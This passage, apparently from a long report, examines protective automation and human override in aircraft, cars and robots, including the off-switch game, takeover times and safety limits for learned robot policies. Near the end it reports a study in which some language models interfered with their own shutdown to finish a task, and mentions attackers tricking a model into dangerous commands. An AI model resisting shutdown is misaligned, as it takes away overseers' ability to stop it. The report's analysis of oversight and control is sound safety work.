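Some people worry that users will instead trust protection too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes Auto GCAS will always save him might fly more aggressively and use the system as a combat tool. The arrows on the display could make this easier, because they show how close he can get to the ground before the system takes over. Lyons and colleagues did not measure whether pilots do this.

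Researchers call this risk compensation, and there is some evidence for it on the road. Aschenbrenner and Biehl reported in 1994 on a fleet of Munich taxis, some of which had anti-lock brakes. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and observers found that their drivers took corners more sharply. Those drivers could feel the benefit whenever they braked hard. An F-16 pilot may never experience an Auto GCAS recovery in his career, so apart from the arrows, the system gives him less reason to change his habits.

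Pilots would also have to fly much more boldly before the benefit disappeared. If the system prevents 98% of ground collisions, pilots would have to get into these dangerous situations 50 times as often for crashes to return to their earlier level. With a system that prevented only half, twice as often would be enough. Equipped F-16s have had no ground collisions, which suggests that there has been no increase close to fiftyfold.

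The extra danger might instead appear in accidents that Auto GCAS cannot prevent. Collisions between aircraft account for about 24% of F-16 losses, and the system does not monitor other aircraft. A pilot who flew more boldly because he no longer feared the ground might hit his wingman. There is little sign of this so far. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory page, the Air Force used to lose about one F-16 a year in such collisions, and the last loss was in 2016. But these accidents are too rare for a few years without one to prove much.

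### When somebody else is in danger

There are two arguments for ranking non-interference above protection. The practical argument is that people disable systems that annoy them, regardless of who is at risk. The moral argument is that a pilot may accept some danger to himself for the sake of his mission. The moral argument does not hold when the danger falls on somebody else, such as a passenger in a light aircraft who has no say in whether the protection is on.

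In the gas plant, the control room operators put up with the robot's needless stops, but the maintenance worker is the one it might hit. Engineers measuring a nuisance budget could ask both when a stop feels too early, since asking only the operators would leave out the person the monitor protects. Suppose the operators want the robot to keep moving until it is 4 metres from the worker, and he wants it to start braking at 5 metres. No setting satisfies them both at the robot's current speed, but a slower robot needs less distance to stop, so he might then accept 4 metres.

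The company could also put the switch where operators cannot reach it. In the formula above, *s* would fall to zero, and designers could accept more false alarms. But operators might bypass the protection some other way, as Urada reportedly did, and a needless stop would still leave the valve leaking. Locking the switch therefore protects the worker only if operators can tolerate the monitor and it does not stop the robot from doing a job that the worker's safety depends on.

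NASA's wider control system for autonomous aircraft, which contains the light-aircraft software, puts human safety first, property second and the mission last. Its designers intended it mainly for uncrewed aircraft, where the people in danger are likely to be on the ground or in other aircraft. They could hardly justify delaying a recovery to avoid interrupting a survey if the delay let the aircraft fly into a house.

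The rule of doing nothing when in doubt also depends on having a pilot. If Auto GCAS cannot rely on its sensors, it stays inactive and leaves control to a trained pilot, who is usually awake and able to see the ground. If the valve robot's monitor did the same, only the unverified main controller would protect the worker from a moving machine. When its scanner fails, the monitor should instead carry out a backup manoeuvre that it has already checked.

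## Whether a person or a machine judges better when time is short

When Auto GCAS stays inactive because its sensor data is unreliable, the pilot must save the aircraft and needs enough time to do it. Every override has the same limit, because someone must notice the danger, decide what to do and signal the machine, and the machine must respond before the harm occurs.

### How long an override takes

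Suppose the valve robot's scanner has failed and the robot is 4 metres from the maintenance worker, moving towards him at 1 metre per second. He takes a second to notice, a second to decide and half a second to press the stop button. By then the robot has travelled 2.5 metres. It needs another metre to react and brake, so it stops half a metre from him. If he had noticed one second later, it would have hit him at full speed, just as its brakes began to work.

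An operator in the control room could react just as quickly and still be too late. If the camera picture arrives half a second late and the stop command takes another half second to reach the robot, the robot travels an extra metre and hits the worker. But if the danger is gas that will take ten minutes to reach a deadly level, a one-second delay hardly matters.

Companies that use remote operators for driverless vehicles can avoid some of this time pressure by having the vehicle stop before the operator takes over. According to *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the remote operator typically takes over when the vehicle is in a minimal-risk state, probably at a standstill. There is less evidence about remote control without anyone at the scene. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) covers about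 14,300 kilometres of remote driving in Las Vegas by trainees, but a safety driver sat in the vehicle throughout and could override them. Stopping first also requires a safe state to stop in, which the valve robot may not have.

On Mars, a human override is often impossible. Radio signals from Earth take about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, depending on where the planets are. When NASA landed the Curiosity rover in 2012, the delay was about 14 minutes and the descent took about seven. By the time controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about seven minutes, so engineers had to put all their judgement about the landing into the software beforehand. Controllers can still make slower decisions, such as choosing a route around soft sand after studying photographs overnight.

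### The off-switch game

Even when there is time to ask a person, the robot needs a reason to accept the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a simple model in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is.

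Suppose that pressing on towards the valve is worth +10 with probability 0.7, because it stops the leak, and −20 with probability 0.3, because it injures the worker. Switching off is worth 0. Acting alone is then worth, on average,

*0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1*

A perfect judge would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to him is worth

*0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7*

If the judge makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth

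*0.7(1 − e) × 10 − 0.3e × 20 = 7 − 13e*

Deferring to the human is better than acting alone as long as the human's error rate, *e*, is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong 40% of the time. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also simplifies the game by giving the human a fixed probability of acting rationally.

Such a poor judge is useful only because the robot is uncertain. If better sensors raised the chance that pressing on is good from 0.7 to 0.95, acting alone would be worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5 − 10.5*e*. The robot should then defer only if the person's error rate, *e*, is below about 10%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is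 a poor judge. They prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting alone, however confident the robot is.

The kind of mistake matters too. Suppose the frightened worker stops every dangerous approach but also nine out of ten good ones. Deferring to him is then worth only 0.7, so the robot would do better on average without him.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, a human allows an action worth *U* with probability

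*1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))*

where a larger *β* means a less reliable judge. If *β* is 10, the human wrongly stops the good approach 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time, and deferring is worth about 4.4. This pattern is plausible for someone with time to think, but less so for a worker who is panicking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the assumption and solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes.

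The basic game also assumes that waiting does no harm. If the worker breathes gas while the robot waits for an answer, and that harm counts as 3, deferring to a perfect judge is worth only 4. Deferring is then better only while *e* is below about 0.23. If the harm from waiting exceeds 6, the robot should act without asking, even if the judge is perfect.

The game has a single decision and a single human, so it cannot represent harm to people in the next room. The robot in the game can also learn what is best only from the human's answer, whereas a real robot might take another gas reading. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the robot have different information, and deferring can be a mistake even if the human is perfectly rational. In the gas plant, the worker may know about a recess in the wall, while the robot has the latest gas reading, so the robot should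 show him the reading when it asks.

### Pilots and collision warnings

Airliners carry a Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. If one becomes a threat, TCAS issues an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if TCAS strengthens or reverses its instruction, according to *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014), a position paper from the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA).

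Pilots often fail to correctly follow instructions from TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar recordings from busy European airspace to examine 1,176 instructions that lasted at least 8 seconds. Judged strictly by the required vertical speed, pilots were correctly following 38% of them after 8 seconds, and 55% of those that lasted at least 12 seconds after 12 seconds. A second method, which allowed for reaction time and gradual acceleration, gave about 55% at both times, with around 30% more moving in the right direction but too weakly. For instructions to climb or descend, correct responses never exceeded 33% by either method.

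EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, explains in its *ACAS Guide* (2025) that pilots who ignore an instruction or do the opposite have usually misunderstood it, obeyed an air traffic controller instead, or trusted their own judgement. Some believe they can see the other aircraft but are looking at the wrong one. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots do this.

Pilots who ignore a TCAS instruction are sometimes right that there is no danger. Many instructions are needless, because TCAS has no data on the height at which an autopilot is about to level off. However, analysts can reliably identify a needless instruction only afterwards, so EUROCONTROL wants pilots to follow every instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Ignoring one can also endanger the other aircraft, because the TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate their manoeuvres. In 2002, as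 two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

Airbus has connected TCAS to the autopilot so that the aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically. SESAR JU's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from a European air-traffic research programme, describes simulations from 2011 of what would happen if every aircraft with TCAS had this function. The results below are for an automatic response that begins after 4 seconds:

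| Response to TCAS | Collision risk remaining |
|---|---|
| Pilots fly by hand, and a fifth do not respond | 33.2% |
| Automatic, but the same pilots still do not respond | 30.9% |
| Automatic on every aircraft | 12.5% |

Most of the improvement came from following more of the instructions, not from flying them faster or more accurately. A slow automatic response could be harmful. If it began after 7 seconds and the same pilots still did not respond, 38.6% of the risk remained.

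A faster response also allows TCAS to wait longer before it intervenes. In another simulation, the aircraft responded after 2 seconds and TCAS issued its instructions 3 seconds later than usual. This avoided some needless instructions and still reduced the collision risk by about 60% compared with pilots flying by hand. But in one encounter, the later instruction was for a different manoeuvre, and the aircraft missed each other by 50 feet instead of 1,200.

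IFALPA accepts automatic response if the system warns pilots before changing the flight path and lets them disengage the autopilot at any time. In the Airbus version, pilots can supervise the manoeuvre or fly it by hand. EUROCONTROL reports that about a third of Airbus A320-family and A330 aircraft used the function in September 2021.

### A lever moved too early

A person can also cause an accident by acting too soon. SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane designed to take tourists to the edge of space, slowed its descent by rotating its tail upwards. Locks held the tail down during the climb, and the crew were supposed to release them at 1.4 times the speed of sound. On a test flight over California in October 2014, the co-pilot released them at about 0.8 times the speed of sound. The air forced the tail up, and the vehicle broke apart. The co-pilot died, and the pilot was seriously injured.

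US accident investigators concluded that Scaled Composites, which built and tested the vehicle, had not protected it against a single human error that could destroy it. The co-pilot was doing his tasks from memory during a short, violent climb. He also had a reason to hurry, because the crew would have had to abandon the flight if the locks were still closed at 1.8 times the speed of sound.

A simple interlock would have timed the unlocking better than the co-pilot did. The right time depended on speed, which the instruments were already measuring, and no special circumstance could have made it safe to release the locks so early. Virgin Galactic later added a device to prevent this. An interlock that failed and kept the tail locked during the return could also be deadly, so the crew might need a way to bypass it after the climb. NASA's crew-override rule likewise lets astronauts override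 automation while still protecting them from their own slips.

### One faulty sensor

In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS acted quickly on a false reading. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

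The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail surface. A different crew had done this on the aircraft's previous flight, reportedly with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the false reading also set off other warnings, which made the problem harder to identify. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about 4 seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

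The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, did use the switches. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface with the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The crews in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes had the authority to override the MCAS software, but not enough time or information to do so. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and the pilots can always pull the nose back up.

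The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) separates automation that a pilot must supervise from automation that gives the pilot no way to intervene. The second kind must respond correctly in every condition. MCAS depended on supervision, but the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The framework also describes automation that needs no supervision while it is working but cannot handle every condition. A person must then take over when it reaches its limits, sometimes after paying no attention for a long time.

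### How long drivers need to take over

Most research on such takeovers concerns cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. Drivers may be reading or watching a film when the car signals them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time from the signal to the driver's first deliberate action, which researchers usually detect when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

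In an analysis of 520 cases from earlier research, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The drivers in those takeovers were probably mostly test drivers already watching the road, so the lower figure may not apply to someone reading a book.

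Circumstances also affect the time. In one experiment, young drivers averaged 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic. In another, young drivers who had been reading averaged 3.6 seconds, and older drivers averaged 4.3.

Designers also have to allow for people much slower than average. The young readers' times had a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If the young readers' times follow a lognormal distribution, a common curve of this shape, these shares of drivers would respond too late:

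| Warning before the automation stops | Drivers who respond too late |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 33% |
| 8 seconds | 3% |
| 12 seconds | 0.3% |

*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) describes a driving-simulator experiment with the same three warning times. Each of the 37 participants worked on another task before the car asked them to take over. A countdown showed the time left, and they pressed a button on the steering wheel to take control.

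A longer warning is not always better. Liang and colleagues report that drivers tend to respond more slowly when they have more time, and may dismiss a very early request to take over as a false alarm. The car also has to detect the problem sooner. At 100 kilometres per hour, it must recognise the problem about 330 metres away to give a 12-second warning. No warning time would have helped with MCAS, because the software could not detect that its sensor was wrong.

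A takeover continues after the driver first turns the wheel. In the experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over from the automation nine times. They had to abandon a memory task, change lanes to avoid a collision ahead, and return to their lane before handing back control. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) focuses on the first seconds after drivers resume control, when the risk is higher. Its 41 participants used a full-scale simulator. All were aged 20 to 35, so they may not represent older drivers.

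Judging by these figures, the worker's 2.5 seconds in the earlier example were probably optimistic for someone busy with another job. If he took the average of 2.72 seconds, the robot would still stop about 30 centimetres away. If he were as slow as the slowest 5% of the young readers, he would need about 7 seconds, and the robot would hit him long before he reached the button. Pressing a stop button is simpler than steering a car, but a worker who has been breathing toxic gas may react more slowly than the drivers in these experiments.

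### Dividing the decisions

The machine should act without waiting for a person if the harm could occur within a few seconds, reliable sensors can confirm the danger, and engineers already know the right response. Braking before the valve robot hits the worker meets these conditions, and so does a TCAS manoeuvre. MCAS met only the first, because it relied on one sensor and its response was wrong when that sensor failed.

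People are more useful when they have at least tens of seconds and can contribute something the designers did not foresee or the sensors cannot detect. The FAA notes that pilots have traditionally handled such situations. If the gas will not become dangerous for several minutes, the worker can reasonably decide whether the robot may pass him at 1 metre. He needs to see the gas reading, and the robot needs a backup plan in case he does not answer.

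When time is short and the sensors are unreliable, neither the person nor the machine is likely to judge well. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by slowing the machine down. At 0.2 metres per second, the valve robot would take 20 seconds to cover the 4 metres to the worker, long enough for almost anyone alert to stop it. Moving this slowly would prolong the leak, so the engineers should use this speed only near people or when the robot's sensors disagree.

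It also matters whether someone can undo the machine's first action. If the robot brakes needlessly on an open floor, an operator can send it forward again a few seconds later. The machine can therefore stop first and let a person decide what to do next. An action that nobody can reverse, such as releasing gas into another room, should wait for a person's approval if there is time to get it.

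## Whether robots run by learned models keep to their limits

Leaving the fastest decisions to a robot makes sense only if engineers know what it will do. They can predict how a robot with a distance sensor and a brake will act, because it brakes whenever the reading falls below the threshold. Many newer robots instead run on a learned policy, a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error to choose actions. In some, a language model plans the steps of a job, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

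Such models can apply limits that no distance rule captures. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of not handing a hot cup of coffee to a child. At the gas plant, an engineer could tell the robot not to leave a hose across the worker's way out. But nobody can prove that the model will always follow the instruction. It may do so in 99 situations and fail in the hundredth, so engineers have to measure how often it complies. They can put the limit into the model's training, into its instructions, or into a separate filter that checks its output.

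### Limits in training

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm on its back. In lunar gravity, it had 10 seconds to walk up to 2.5 metres over rough ground, hills or craters and bring its hand to a given position and angle. The safety limits protect the robot, because nobody on the Moon could repair it, but engineers could train a limit on distance from people in the same way.

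During training, the policy collects a reward at each of 50 steps a second. Breaking a soft limit gives it a chance *δ* of losing the rest of its reward:

*δ = p × (size of the breach / largest breach seen in training)*

The maximum chance, *p*, rises from 5% to 25% during training. A robot that breaks a hard limit always loses the rest of its reward. If it breaks several soft limits at once, only the largest *δ* counts, so a smaller breach alongside a larger one adds no further penalty.

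Suppose engineers trained the valve robot this way, rewarding it only for closing the valve and setting a soft limit of 2 metres from the worker. Passing him takes ten steps inside the limit, and the breach at each step is a tenth as deep as the worst one in training. *δ* is then 2.5% at each step, and the robot keeps on average 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, of its reward. If going round him gives only a 70% chance of closing the valve in time, the robot learns to pass him inside the limit. If the breach were as deep as the worst one, the robot would keep only 6% of its reward on average, so it would learn to go round.

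To find out what the soft limits contributed, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained a second policy without them. They then ran each policy on 5,000 simulated robots and measured the share of time that the robots spent breaking each limit:

| Limit | Trained with soft limits | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Walking speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
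| Leg posture | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Slipping feet | 2.52% | 4.27% |

With the limits, the robot's hand was on average 3.22 centimetres from the target on easy ground, and accuracy stayed broadly the same without them. Keeping the knees within their limits therefore had almost no effect on how well the robot did its job, but the robot did not learn to do it from the task alone.

The walking-speed limit conflicted with the task. At the permitted 0.25 metres per second, the robot can cover 2.5 metres in 10 seconds, which is the distance to the farthest targets. That leaves no time to spare, so the robot must either break the limit or miss those targets. On the steepest hills tested for this, it exceeded the limit 15.14% of the time. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues regard these breaches as the intended behaviour of a soft limit. The designers created the conflict through their choice of distance,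 speed and time, and a longer time limit would have eased it.

These percentages measure how long a robot broke a limit, but not by how much. A walking speed of 0.26 metres per second counts the same as 0.5, although 0.5 would be far more dangerous near a person.

The policy trained with all the limits never broke a hard one in this test. It never fell, hit anything with a part other than its feet, or put a foot down too hard. But 5,000 runs of 10 seconds add up to only about 14 hours. That is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that breaches happen no more than about once every four and a half hours, which is very far from the one in a million hours discussed earlier. Unlike a hard limit in a monitor, a hard limit in training only removes any reward for breaking it, so the robot can still break it by mistake in a situation unlike those in training.

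Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also found that this kind of training can weaken the penalties that designers often subtract from the reward to discourage behavior such as using too much power. A breach shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so the penalty for wasting power falls just when the robot is straining its joints. The researchers avoided the problem by giving the robot a positive reward for saving power instead.

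### Limits in the instructions

Engineers can also write limits in ordinary language and give them to a model along with its task. Researchers at Google DeepMind call a list of such rules a robot constitution. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated theirs from pictures of dangerous situations:

1. They took images from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks.
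2. A model suggested a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change.
3. The model wrote instructions that would have good, neutral or bad results in that scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.
4. In the best-performing method, software combined the rules into a constitution, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with those already in it.
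5. For some constitutions, a model then looked for a situation in which a rule gave the wrong result and amended the rule. It did this up to ten times.

They scored the constitutions on a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. A model receives a situation and an instruction, and decides whether the instruction violates the constitution. Its answer counts as correct if it matches people's judgement of whether the instruction is undesirable. They also tested a corrupted model, which they had told to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

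| Constitution | Normal model | Corrupted model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The best overall score that Sermanet and colleagues report, 84.3%, is the average of the two figures in the last row. With a normal model, that constitution was only about 4 percentage points better than none, and the model still disagreed with people about one time in eight. The constitution is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. A two-line constitution built on the idea of a good person, amended once, scored slightly higher with a normal model, at 88.8%, but only 61.3% with a corrupted one. Detailed rules therefore seem to be most useful when the model's own judgement is unreliable. The 33.6% score for a corrupted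 model without a constitution exaggerates their benefit, because the team had to ask that model whether an instruction was undesirable after telling it to reverse that very judgement.

Written rules can cause nuisance activations too. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a problem because one of its rules protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that interpreting a constitution requires common sense, and say that their constitutions are not meant for uses that require safety guarantees.

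A constitution may also leave the hardest conflicts to the model. Under one of the generated lists, the robot must put people's safety above its own goals. This rule does not help at the gas plant, where both the gas and the robot endanger the worker. The model would have to choose between the dangers itself, and a small change in the scene might change its choice.

Jindal and colleagues developed a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, and used it to test models available in September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate at judging how an action would affect it, and the top score was 74%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also recognised risks much less reliably in videos than in text.

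The models did worst when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture. For example, the instructions might set a lifting limit of 20 kilograms and ask the model to point to the objects the robot can safely lift. Across 164 such problems, the models broke the stated limit between 38.6% and 75% of the time. Evidently, a model can fail to recognise a heavy object even when it has the rule against lifting one.

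Timing was another weakness. When asked to name the last moment in a video when somebody could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. The valve robot travels 75 centimetres in that time. All the models followed physical limits better when they had more time to reason, and models given extra training on such problems outperformed all of them. But a robot near a person may not have time for longer reasoning, and the smaller, faster models generally scored lower.

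Google DeepMind has since released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's work while a VLA controls its movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark alongside the model, and this benchmark comes closer to testing what a robot would do. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

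Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report results from the developer's own tests of the model. It outperformed its predecessor and rival models at following safety instructions and detecting people. It also stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came near and resumed work once the area was clear. On tests related to task completion, it identified key moments in videos with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds, but it correctly judged how far a task had progressed only 57.4% of the time.

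Google DeepMind does not recommend relying on the model for protection. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That would rule out the valve robot. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also describes stopping for people as an ongoing research feature and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

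Learned models may also fail to follow instructions about stopping. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some language models interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task. Researchers dispute whether unclear instructions explain the interference. The finding is another reason to put a robot's stop button on a separate circuit that the model cannot control.

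### Filters on the output

A filter leaves the model unchanged and checks each action before the robot carries it out. If a language model plans in whole steps, such as "open the vent", engineers can write the limit in temporal logic. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) built a check of this kind in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. At the gas plant, for example, a rule against venting gas into a room with a person in it would become

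*G (person_in_room → ¬venting)*

A language model can translate the sentence into the formula, and an engineer can check the translation. Software then turns the formula into a small state machine that tracks what has happened. If the next step would break the rule, the filter blocks it and sends the reason back to the language model, which can propose something else, such as asking the worker to leave first. For a rule like "do not reopen the valve until an engineer has inspected it", the state machine records whether the inspection has taken place.

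The engineer needs to check the translation carefully, because a formula can look right and mean something else. Consider

*G (venting → F ¬person_in_room)*

This lets the robot vent the gas immediately, as long as the worker leaves later. Even the correct formula protects him only if the robot detects him in the room. The filter may also block every plan the language model proposes, for instance if the worker is unconscious and cannot leave.

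A VLA produces a stream of small movements instead of named steps, so its filter usually works with distances. *VLSA* (2025) adds a safety layer to existing VLAs, using the control barrier functions described earlier. Such a filter needs information about where the obstacles are and which object the robot is supposed to touch. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) draws on information already inside the VLA, taken from a part of the network that weights some inputs more heavily than others, so the same method can work with different VLAs.

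The researchers tested that filter on simulated tasks with obstacles in the robot's way. Some obstacles move for 1.5 seconds and then stop, and the filter has to update the obstacles' positions 20 times a second. The researchers report how often the robot completes its task, how often it hits an obstacle, and how often it completes the task without hitting anything. The third figure is necessary because it can't be worked out from the first two. If a robot completes 80% of its runs and has a collision in 20%, the share of runs that are both successful and safe could be anywhere from 60%, if every collision happened in a successful run, to 80%, if every collision happened in a failed one.

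Safety filters work better when they receive obstacles' exact positions than when they receive only camera images. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests both kinds, with the limits given in words. Both reduced collisions compared with no filter. Robots completed more tasks with the filters that received exact positions, and had similar or fewer collisions. With the camera-only filters, collision rates were still high when the robot was grabbing or wiping something.

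*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes another way to build a safety filter that works from a camera. Engineers start with a barrier function that uses the true positions, then train a network to imitate it using only what the robot can observe. This makes the filter practical in places without a precise map, but a proof about the original barrier function does not automatically apply to the network. Engineers therefore need to measure the filter's compliance as well as the policy's.

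The same is true when a second language model does the checking. Sermanet and colleagues asked a second model to review the dangerous commands that an attacker had tricked a first model into giving in seven driving situations. The second model caught all seven with some constitutions and five with others. Seven cases are too few to show how reliable the check is, and two models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

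A filter can also interrupt a robot that is doing well, as the monitor in *RESCUE* did. Training can reduce this problem if it teaches the robot to stay away from the filter's limits. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues trained a controller together with its filter, which made infeasible cases rarer in their warehouse simulation.

Engineers therefore have good reason to combine the methods. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which a model assesses whether an action is safe and separate low-level systems handle dangers such as collisions. The valve robot's instructions could cover the hose across the worker's exit, which would be hard to write as a formula. But its distance limit should depend on a conventional sensor and filter, which engineers can check separately from the model.

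### A standard still in draft

The two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, are preparing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification for AI in safety functions, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the requirements will apply to AI inside a safety function, to conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and to AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A network trained to recognise the worker and stop the valve robot would be part of a safety function. A laser scanner and relay that stopped a robot run by a VLA would be a conventional safety function protecting people from AI.

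The specification was still in development in spring 2026. ISO/IEC closed voting and comments on a committee draft of the examples on 11 April. The published document on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report that describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. A company that wants a learned model to protect the worker would therefore have to build much of the safety argument itself, whereas with a scanner and relay it could base more of the argument on established safety standards.
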